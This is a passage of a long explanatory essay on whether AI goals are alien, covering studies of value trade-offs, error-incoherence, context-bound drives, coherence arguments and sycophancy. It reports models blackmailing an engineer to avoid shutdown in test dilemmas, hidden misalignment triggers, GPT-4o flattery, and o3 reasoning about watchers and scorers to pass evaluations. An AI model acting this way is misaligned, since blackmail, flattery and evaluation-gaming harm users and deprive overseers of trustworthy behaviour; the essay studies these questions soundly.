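Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. They asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models compared pairs of entries without knowing what was at stake. The researchers also ran three comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse when something prompted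 them to.

| Comparison | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement to do well against none | 76.8% |
| Told that it is "world-class" against told that it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning would fund something harmful against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

A result of 50% means no difference, and the first figure is within the margin of error of 50%. The models had room to improve, since encouragement made their entries better. They could also respond to consequences, since they wrote worse entries for harmful causes. But their own rankings of outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of their entries.

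A ranking that appears only in answers to forced choices is at most a very narrow goal. It could still affect decisions that resemble those choices, such as recommending which of two charities should get a grant. But a model might have a preference without connecting it to less direct ways of acting on it, such as writing a better essay to win money for a cause. So far, the evidence shows that language models make consistent and sometimes disturbing choices, but not that they pursue those trade-offs across their other work.

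### When is a different weighting alien?

People also weigh lives unequally. Most parents would save their own child before two strangers, and governments spend far more to protect their own citizens than to protect foreigners. So weighing lives unequally is not enough to make a goal alien.

Leaving out something most people value also isn't enough to make a goal strange. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experiences, or pleasant experiences with no contact with reality. These are two of the omissions that Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future, yet some people endorse them after thinking about them. Similarly, some utilitarians would fill the universe with pleasure, while others want only to prevent suffering and might prefer the universe empty, yet the two groups agree about most everyday cases.

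A better test is whether someone could give a reason for the weighting that others would recognise as a reason, even if they rejected it. A parent and both kinds of utilitarian can do this, but the man who ignores future Tuesdays can't. By this test, GPT-4o's ranking is partly ordinary. It placed lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and those above lives in the United States, which might reflect a familiar wish to favour people in poorer countries. That wouldn't explain why it valued Japanese lives so far above American ones. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models get much of their ranking from their training text. If so, the ranking could combine many people's reasons into a mixture that no single person would accept as a whole.

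A trade-off made for a recognisable reason can still be too extreme to count as ordinary disagreement, depending on what the numbers measure. The hospital AI that gave survival and comfort equal weight preferred 96 survivors with an average comfort of 65 to 98 survivors with an average of 60. Health economists often multiply the length of life by its quality. If comfort meant quality of life over the patients' remaining years, and all the patients had the same number of years left, this method would also favour the first plan, by 6,240 to 5,880. Many doctors would disagree, but they would understand the argument. If comfort meant only how patients felt during a week in hospital, hardly anyone would accept two more deaths to raise the average by five points.

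## What if an AI has drives that change with context instead of one goal?

The last of the four hospital systems pursued recovery on the ward and speed in the billing office. "Incoherent" is a natural word for this system because its actions do not serve one consistent set of aims. People also call AI systems incoherent for two other reasons.

A system may usually do the right thing but occasionally make random errors, which serve no aim and differ each time. Or it can have competing drives. If it has drives toward both recovery and speed wherever it works, it may favor recovery on one occasion and speed on the next.

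Suppose researchers give each system the same ward task and the same billing task six times each. In the table, R means the system helped the patient recover, S means it saved time in a way that was worse for the patient, and × means it made a mistake that did neither.

| Type of incoherence | Ward task | Billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | R R × R R × | R × R R × R |
| Context-bound drives | R R R R R R | S S S S S S |
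| Competing drives | R S R R S R | S R R R S R |

We can fully predict the system with context-bound drives once we know where it is working. The other two systems go wrong equally often, but every failure of the one with competing drives favors speed. Competing drives can also show up within a single run, for example if the system orders a scan and then discharges the patient before the results arrive.

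A system can have two conflicting values and still be coherent. In the formula for U, it can give recovery and speed fixed weights and settle every conflict the same way. It becomes incoherent if the weights shift from run to run, or if one drive keeps undoing what the other does.

### Measuring random errors

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by not consistently pursuing anything. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into two parts:

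error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The researchers then added up both parts over all the questions and calculated

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

This is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

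The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about attitudes that matter for safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives.

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding was that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This might only reflect difficulty, since hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short runs of the same question. The long runs were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were still much less consistent.

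This doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model inconsistent, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Some of the safety questions were open-ended, with no single right answer from which to measure bias. For these, the researchers measured only how much the answers differed in meaning, and this variation also increased with length. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently nearly every time.

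Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. But on the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards a single target. The target was the lowest point of a mathematical valley in four dimensions, much steeper in some directions than in others. Each network learned from about 20,000 recorded descents, then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

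That is weak evidence about how an AI would acquire a wrong goal. Every recorded descent headed for the right target, so the networks had no obvious proxy to learn like the end wall in CoinRun. The networks also chose their steps without randomness, so "variance" here means the spread between runs from different starting points, not between repeated runs of the same task.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They make an exception for goals that developers mistakenly reward. The scoring in their experiments matched what the researchers wanted, so this kind of failure was unlikely to appear.

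### What the measure leaves out

The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that we can learn little about a model's goals from how its errors divide between bias and variance. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of the model's error comes from variance, so it counts as almost completely incoherent even though it is rarely wrong. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent.

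The scores for software repair have the same property. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model whose code passes a certain test in a proportion p of runs has an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence on a single test is the pass rate. A model that passes 99 times in 100 therefore gets a higher incoherence score (0.99) than one that passes 10 times in 100 (0.1).

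This also helps answer the objection that the finding about length is trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. On any single software test, more mistakes would *lower* the score, so the finding needs some other explanation, though not necessarily one about goals.

If R is the right outcome, the hospital system with random errors and the one with competing drives both score 0.67 on this measure, so a high score can't distinguish the two. The system with context-bound drives scores 0 because it fails in exactly the same way every time, so a low score can't rule out such drives.

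The essay also points out that a model can miss a target because it lacks the ability to hit it. The smallest networks in the valley experiment had a large bias, but not because they had a different goal. When bias falls as networks grow, this may only reflect greater competence.

One of the researchers replied in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The measure doesn't cover how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run are related. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, and promised a revision.

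The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* is more careful. Its abstract now calls the measure "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence", and the blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But the paper still concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures probably won't correspond to any stable goal. That conclusion goes well beyond what multiple-choice questions and software tests can support.

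Another reader proposed separating three causes of failure in long tasks. Suppose the hospital's AI prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The AI may have read about the allergy early in a long file and lost track of it. It may never have checked for allergies, although it could have. Or it may have considered the allergy and prescribed penicillin anyway. A reminder just before the decision should prevent the error if the AI lost track, and a prompt to look for missing information should prevent it if the AI never checked. If the AI still prescribes penicillin after both, its values are more likely to be the problem.

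The same reader predicted that losing track would explain most of the rise in inconsistency with length. If so, the rise comes mainly from limits in memory and attention, and an AI with an excellent memory could still have any of the four kinds of alien goal.

### Do smarter things seem less coherent?

The paper grew out of an earlier survey by its co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Four people listed a total of 60 entries, covering AI models, living creatures, famous humans and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

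The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. One reason may be that the coherence question combined several ideas, including how well something's behaviour could be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function and how far it was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Someone who plays the cello, breeds tortoises and runs a bakery, all very efficiently, would score low for pursuing a single fixed aim but high for not undermining themselves.

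There are other possible explanations for the pattern. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but seem less so because we understand less of what they do. For organisations, using a list of well-known ones could have created the pattern. An organisation that is neither clever nor well coordinated seldom becomes well known, so the less clever organisations on the list would tend to be well coordinated, even if the two qualities were unrelated in organisations generally. Sohl-Dickstein presents the survey as a pilot, with a small group of raters from similar backgrounds.

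Mazeika and colleagues used a different meaning of coherence and found the opposite. Larger language models had fewer circular preferences, so by that standard the more capable models were more coherent. We can't assess a claim that AI becomes more or less coherent as it improves until we know which meaning of coherence is intended.

### Good behaviour in one setting and bad behaviour in another

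The clearest evidence for drives that change with context comes from models that behave well in chat but badly when they act on their own. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did this in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model had access to a company's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's misbehavior mainly to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. The paper suggests that in situations unlike those conversations, the model fell back on what it had learned from human text, which includes many stories about AIs that behave badly. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was given a name other than Claude.

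Training on similar dilemmas reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15% when the examples only showed an AI resisting the temptation, and to about 3% when they also showed good ethical reasoning. But improvement on the tests did not guarantee improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like these, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

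Kutasov and colleagues got better results from a less obvious method, training a model on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. This method did as well on the tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment. So with suitable training, good behaviour can carry over between chatting and acting.

But some of the split remained. After training models on documents about Claude's constitution, the researchers asked each model about beliefs in two ways, "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The answers differed systematically, even in Opus 4.5. It is as if the model had learned what Claude values without fully seeing itself as Claude.

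In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar pattern in a model that behaved well in chat after safety training but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it acted through tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The context that changes an AI's behavior can be very odd. Researchers had already found that training a language model to write insecure computer code can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in harmless examples can hide this problem while seeming to prevent it. Models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code could look fine on standard tests but still misbehave when asked to format their answers as Python strings (pieces of text inside a program).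 This format made the request look more like the insecure code they had trained on. With such triggers, models did worse things than anything in their training examples.

Training a model on examples of good behaviour can make it behave worse, mainly in the domain that the examples cover. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes this effect in small models. One Llama model gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on privacy examples, compared with 13% after training on safety examples.

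A drive trained in one context can spread to others. OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality made its models mention goblins more often even when using other personalities. Whether a drive spreads seems to depend on details of training whose effects nobody can yet predict well.

These studies show that a model's behaviour depends on context, but its underlying aim may not. A model that always tries to continue whatever story it seems to be in will help with homework in an ordinary conversation and may resort to blackmail in something that reads like a thriller, though its disposition is the same in both. Context also doesn't always determine what a model does. Before the extra training, the model that Kutasov and colleagues tested behaved well in most runs of the same dilemmas. A single system can have drives that depend on context, conflicts between those drives and random errors all at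 once.

### Shard theory

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, treats context-bound drives as a normal result of reinforcement learning. It describes a mind as a collection of "shards", tendencies that training strengthened because they led to reward in certain situations, and that become active in similar situations. A hospital AI might have one shard that favours recovery when it is viewing a patient's chart and another that favours speed when it is processing an unpaid bill. Neither requires a plan for the whole hospital, just as a squirrel can hoard food without planning for winter. When several shards are active together, they compete to influence the decision. On this view, it may be a mistake to look for a single goal behind the system's behaviour, because training never had to produce one.

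### People are inconsistent too

Inconsistency alone seems a poor reason to call context-bound drives alien, because humans are inconsistent too. Sohl-Dickstein regards humans as "hot messes", meaning that their behavior is incoherent. A manager can be patient with their children and ruthless with their staff. Drives can also defeat each other over time, as when people resolve every January to get fit and give up by February.

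People's behaviour also changes with context, but usually because of things we can understand, such as tiredness, anger or an audience. Nobody becomes cruel because they have to write their answers as Python strings. An AI that did would resemble Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, because in both cases what triggers the change gives no recognisable reason for it. The trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found is alien by this standard, although the bad behaviour that follows may be quite familiar. An AI that turns to blackmail because it seems to be in a story about a treacherous machine is less alien, since anyone who has seen films about such machines can follow the connection.

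A person remembers how they behave in different settings. A manager who is ruthless at work and kind at home may feel uneasy about the contrast, or hear about it from someone who knows them in both places. An AI may be working in thousands of separate conversations at once, and the copy in a hospital's billing office may never find out how the copy on the ward behaves. An AI could therefore keep two sharply opposed drives for a long time without anything prompting it to reconcile them.

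### Would greater capability unify an AI's drives?

AI companies want systems that can work on one project for days. A system that keeps changing its aims halfway through will fail, so training should favour consistent aims within a project. But the aims could still differ between projects. For example, training for long tasks might produce a hospital AI that relentlessly pursues patients' recovery when working on the ward and speed when working in billing.

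One commenter on the critical essay distinguished *absolute coherence*, the ability to make many parts work together, from *relative coherence*, how well the parts work together compared with how well they could. The commenter's example was Google, which can do far more now than when it had ten employees, but whose parts probably fall further short of how well they could work together. Increasing capability clearly requires more absolute coherence, but it may not require more relative coherence.

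Sohl-Dickstein treats a system's effectiveness as roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 40 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness still doubles, from 8 to 16. A system can therefore become less coherent and more effective at the same time, which matters for the argument about catastrophe.

Reflection might reconcile an AI's drives even though capability alone does not. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that an intelligent system could notice that its drives conflict and decide to address the conflict. But the result could depend on the context in which the system reflected. If the hospital AI reviewed its conduct while working in billing, it might conclude that its concern for recovery was the mistake. It might also choose a compromise that gives each drive a fixed weight, or decide that the drives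 were not worth reconciling. People often take up new interests without asking how they contribute to the old ones, and an AI that can already get most of what it wants may gain little from making its drives consistent.

### Coherence arguments

There is also a more formal reason to expect unity. Suppose an AI prefers operating theatre A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap a theatre for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then has the same theatre and £3 less, and would make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

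Drives that change with context can have a similar effect. The hospital AI uses an hour of staff time to move a patient's discharge from Tuesday to Friday when it is working on the ward, then uses another hour to move it back when it is working in billing.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition rules out circular preferences, and another requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. According to the coherence argument for AI, a capable agent would not keep wasting resources, so it would come to meet these conditions and behave like a maximiser with a single goal.

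The usual reply is that the theorem doesn't limit what the utility function is about. For example, an AI that obeys the rule "never lie to a patient" could give a score of 1 to every course of action in which it tells no such lies and 0 to all the others. Its preferences would be consistent and free of cycles, yet it wouldn't need any preference about what the world looks like in ten years. An agent that follows rules can therefore be coherent without a long-term consequentialist goal, meaning a goal about how the world turns out far in the future.

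The same move can make even context-bound drives look coherent. If "Friday, decided on the ward" and "Friday, decided in billing" count as different outcomes, the AI can consistently want one and not the other. It still uses up two hours of staff time, but that is a loss by its own standards only if it cares about staff time. If we accept this reply, though, the theorem no longer predicts much, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if the outcomes are described finely enough.

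An agent can also fail to meet the conditions without being open to a money pump. For example, it might not prefer either of two very different treatments, yet not regard them as equally good. Such an agent can protect itself by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

Coherence arguments apply more strongly to an AI that already cares about results over a long period. If the hospital AI wanted as many patients as possible to recover this year, fewer would recover because of the wasted hours, so it would have a reason to change its behaviour in billing to serve that goal. An AI without any such goal would need some other reason to acquire one.

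The pressure could also come from outside. A hospital would notice the wasted hours and might retrain the AI to stop moving discharge dates back and forth. But the AI would get the same reward for consistency whichever drive gave way, so it could learn to send patients home on Tuesday.

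## Can behaviour show which kind of difference is present?

The hospital's four AI systems were easy to tell apart because the story specified their goals. People have to infer a real system's goal from its behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several kinds of goal. Flattery is a useful test case because researchers have studied it closely and any of the four kinds of difference could explain it.

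On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. (Sycophancy is flattery and excessive agreement by AI.) OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests, and the few users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term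 feedback.

This explains what went wrong with the reward, but not what goal the model learned from it.

### Four readings and four tests

A model that flatters users may have approval as its goal. That would be foreign content, because people like approval but hardly anyone values a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer for its own sake. The model may instead respond to a category of its own that only overlaps with approval, which would be a missing concept. Its goals may include both truth and kindness, but with far too much weight on kindness. Or it may flatter only when certain cues appear, such as a chatty tone.

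People often choose a reading without testing it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which assumes the first reading. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares flattery to the squirrel's hoarding instinct, but also says AIs learn to do whatever makes people press thumbs-up. These are different goals. An AI with a squirrel-like impulse would keep complimenting a user who hated it, while one that wanted a thumbs-up would stop.

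Four tests could help to separate the readings:

| Test | Wants approval | Follows an unfamiliar category | Overweights kindness | Responds to cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approval from truth | Gives whatever answer the user will approve of, including harsh criticism | Usually pleases the user, but fails to in cases that nobody can characterise | Bends the truth to spare feelings, unless the truth matters a great deal | Flatters when the cue is present, whether or not the user likes it |
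| Offer graded trade-offs | Is honest only as far as honesty pleases | Changes its answer at points that match no human scale | Gives up truth for kindness at a steady but excessive rate | Has a different rate for each cue |
| Change the setting | Changes only if what pleases the user changes | Changes whenever the unfamiliar category does | Keeps the same rate | Switches with the cue |
| Find and alter the internal representation | Altering one representation of approval changes both agreement and praise | Altering some component changes flattery, but no human description fits it | Altering truth or kindness separately shifts the balance | Altering the flattery component matters only when the cue is present |

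### Separating approval from truth

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked a small model, Llama-3-8B, whether it agreed with each of two opposite claims on 25 topics. Buchan prompted it to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as whether cats are better than dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took 93% of the time on average. But it agreed with plainly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time.

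Asking about both sides helps distinguish flattery from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time when users said books are better than films, and disagreed about as often when they preferred films, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books.

A model whose only goal was to please its user should agree with a flat-earther as readily as with a cat lover. The result suggests that the model gives some weight to truth. However, the people who rate answers in training may mark down obvious falsehoods, so a model whose goal was the raters' approval would also reject the claim that the Earth is flat.

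Results on harder questions are less reassuring. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested a larger model, Qwen3-30B, on commonly misunderstood subjects, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport. Nearly half of its answers agreed with misinformation the user had suggested. The researchers did not check whether the model knew the right answers, so some of this agreement may be due to ignorance.

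Flattery often doesn't require a factual error. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work. To study this kind of flattery, researchers need cases where someone has to decide how much of an unwelcome opinion to reveal.

### How bad does the cake have to be?

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, borrowed such a case from research on human politeness. Someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker privately rates it from one to five stars and must choose one of eight remarks, such as calling it "not amazing". The researchers then looked for the weights that best accounted for each model's choices:

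U = w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · appearance

Information is high if the listener could work out the star rating from the remark. Kindness is high if the remark makes the rating sound good. Appearance is high if the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants others to see. A separate number, φ, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. This is the earlier formula for a goal, with these three familiar features.

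Without special instructions, the models mostly projected more honesty than kindness. Versions that reasoned before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than those that did not. The researchers also told models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to make the listener feel good rather than give informative feedback. All of them moved towards a low φ, a high weight on appearance, and low weights on information and kindness, which Murthy and colleagues had proposed as the signature of sycophancy.

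They behaved like a speaker who cares about *seeming* kind. People responded differently to similar instructions, putting a weight of 0.62 on appearance when they were trying to be informative and 0.44 when they were trying to be kind. If the signature is right, it corrects the third reading, because a flatterer's mistake would be to overvalue looking kind rather than kindness itself, though that is still a familiar human fault.

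But these models had been asked to flatter. Murthy and colleagues suggest applying the method to models that developers have trained to flatter, which would be a better test. The method also includes only three considerations, all of them human. If a model responded to something else, its influence could appear only as odd weights on those three. And as with the measured trade-offs between lives, weights that describe a model's multiple-choice answers may not describe its other behaviour.

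The weights also moved much further with the instructions than people's did. A fixed but excessive weight on kindness can't explain that.

### Changing the setting

Buchan's model was even more sensitive to its instructions. On topics where it had flattered users, its agreement rate fell from 93% with a casual question to 5% with a neutral one, and to 2% when the prompt described it as an expert giving an honest assessment.

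This looks like a drive to agree that a friendly conversation triggers, but the results also fit a model that wants approval. The neutral prompt also dropped the words "I think", so the opinion no longer clearly belonged to the user and the model had less reason to expect that agreeing would please anyone. The expert prompt did attribute the opinion to a user but asked for honesty, so a model that wanted approval might have expected to earn it by disagreeing.

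*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 openly available models characters to play that varied in agreeableness. Without these characters, the models' sycophancy scores ranged from 0.12 to 1.00. Playing an agreeable character made some models much more sycophantic, but did not affect others or made them less sycophantic. A single explanation of sycophancy may therefore not cover every model.

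*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tended to agree with users more when they had information from earlier conversations, though this varied between models. They slanted their answers towards a user's political views only when they could accurately infer those views. A crude cue, such as a long or friendly conversation, should have produced the slant even without that inference. The political result therefore fits approval-seeking better, although the user's apparent politics could itself be the cue.

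### Altering flattery from the inside

Researchers can also look for a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to flattery, much as others did for chess concepts in AlphaZero. They take the average activity for flattering answers and subtract the average for other answers. This gives a direction w, which they add to the activity h while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α should increase flattery, and a negative α should reduce it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the search for such directions in 2025. Their method turns a description of a character trait into contrasting answers, filters them, and extracts a "persona vector" from those that remain. Researchers can use these vectors to monitor, strengthen or weaken traits such as sycophancy.

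So models have internal activity that tracks flattery and can influence it, but all four readings allow for that. It would be more revealing to know whether one representation controls every form of flattery.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that similar behaviours can have different internal representations. They compared agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise such as "You are fantastic", mostly using simple sums and facts that the model could demonstrably get right. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction in the model's activations, with a similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity was about 0.07. Praise had a largely separate direction throughout.

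The researchers could also change each behaviour separately. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers, while the largest effect on either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Anthropic's single direction for sycophancy could still work because a direction built from mixed examples overlaps with the separate direction for each behaviour in them.

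This is evidence against a single approval mechanism that directly produces all flattery. It doesn't rule out approval as the goal, since a person who wants to be liked may also have separate habits of agreeing and paying compliments. In the main experiment, the model almost never agreed with false claims until the researchers altered it, so the experiment shows how the researchers could produce flattery but doesn't explain why GPT-4o flattered people.

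An intervention may change a behaviour without acting on its usual cause. Kelkar and colleagues tested directions for playing a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate, which weren't built to affect sycophancy. On one measure, these directions reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as a purpose-built direction did in one model and 98% as much in another, though they were nearly unrelated to that direction. In the second model, random directions also reduced sycophancy on average, so any sufficiently strong push may produce part of the effect.

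Internal tests can still distinguish cases that look alike from outside. Buchan used a direction for disagreement in general, which reduced agreement on the flattery topics by 89% and agreement with well-established facts by 14%. The ethics of zoos was an exception. The model had agreed with both sides, 73% and 87% of the time, much as it did about cats and dogs. Buchan's formula used that behaviour to predict a drop of 72%, but the actual drop was 24%. Buchan suggests that a value learned in training may have produced behaviour that looked like flattery.

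If flattery were a strange mixture of familiar values, its direction in a model's activations might be a sum of the directions for those values. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes such sums, including flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness. Researchers could test these hypotheses by adding the combined direction to the activations and checking whether the model agrees with users more.

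### Readings that still look the same

The results best fit a model that weighs both truth and pleasing people, with weights that change with the setting. They fit poorly with a model whose weights are fixed or one that simply agrees with everyone. Several explanations remain possible, however, because the experiments rarely isolate situations in which those explanations predict different behaviour.

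To tell whether a model flatters users to win approval or in response to a chatty tone, researchers could have a chatty user ask for blunt criticism and reward it. A model that seeks approval should become blunt, while one that responds to the tone should keep flattering.

Approval-seeking can also look like an excessive concern for kindness. People usually dislike discovering that someone has misled them about something important, so a model that wanted approval would be more honest when more was at stake. A better test would use serious flaws that the user could never discover. A model that valued truth at all for its own sake should still mention some of them, but one that wanted only approval would have no reason to.

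The hardest possibility to exclude is that the AI's goal rests on a concept humans lack. If a machine category coincides with approval in every case researchers try, they can't distinguish the two from behaviour. The internal experiments don't help much because, like probes, they start from human labels. In the experiment that hid an objective in a language model, the researchers at least knew what they had put there, whereas nobody has a known objective against which to check findings about GPT-4o.

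Repeated failure to explain a model's behaviour could still be evidence that its goal involves a concept humans lack. Suppose a model flattered some users and not others, and researchers couldn't explain the difference by approval, kindness or any other cue they could think of. If another network could learn to predict which users the model would flatter, but nobody could say what those users had in common, a missing concept would become more likely.

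### Strange words for ordinary aims

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published reasoning texts from o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its thoughts before answering. Some of the language was bizarre, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which a commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes. A reader might naturally suspect that the model's goal was equally bizarre.

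Yet the aim is often easy to state and understand. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. In one text, the model wrote in broken English that it wanted to pass. In another, it considered breaking a rule against using code, then decided to obey because someone might see that it had run the code.

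METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar motive in agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The odd words are not a reliable sign of bad behaviour either. Another commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* pointed out that they were more common when o3 answered science questions than in tests for scheming. Commenters disagree about whether the words are a private shorthand, a gradual drift away from English or just filler. One of the researchers involved attributes most of the repetition to later safety training, because texts from before that training contain much less of it.

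Even when a model plainly states its aim, that aim may not be the real reason it acted. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Apollo's Bronson Schoen argues that a model's stated reason often fits several incompatible explanations. A model that writes about wanting to pass a test might value a high score for its own sake, want the score so that it gets released, or be repeating a habit that training rewarded.

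OpenAI changed the setting by telling the model that it was taking a test and that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its release. During training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated. This reasoning did not increase when a score *below* the threshold would prevent release, so it depended on the incentives and was not just a verbal habit.

But some kinds of reasoning can also disappear from what a model writes. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, reasoning about scoring or oversight appeared in 54.9% of texts late in one stage of training, but in only 2.7% from the released version. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about scoring and oversight.

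## What did earlier writers mean when they called AI goals alien?

Writers called AI goals alien long before there were systems to run such tests on. The earliest writers argued from what minds could be like in principle. Later ones argued from evolution, the opacity of neural networks and the behaviour of chatbots. These arguments support different conclusions, and some are not about goals.

### Stranger than extraterrestrials

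In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote several blog posts about the space of possible minds. He argued that people who generalise about minds from human cases are working from a tiny cluster of examples, because all human brains share one basic design. He also argued that there could be as many as 2 to the power of a trillion minds even if we count only those whose full description fits into a trillion bits. Each of these minds is another chance for a claim about all of them to be false, or for a claim that at least one has some trait to be true.

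This is a good reason not to assume that every intelligent machine would be curious, easily bored, or kind. But it doesn't show which of the four kinds of difference to expect, because the space of possible minds contains all four hospital systems, along with a fifth that simply wants patients to get well. To know which to expect, we would have to know which kinds of minds training tends to produce, and we can't learn that by counting possible minds.

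The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper and in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI's motives could be less like ours than an extraterrestrial's. An extraterrestrial would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, while an AI need not care about any of these. His examples of possible AI goals were counting grains of sand, calculating the digits of pi and making paperclips. All three are foreign content, since anyone can describe them. Bostrom added that simple goals like these would be easier to build than human values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but less clearly so if a network first learns from human text.

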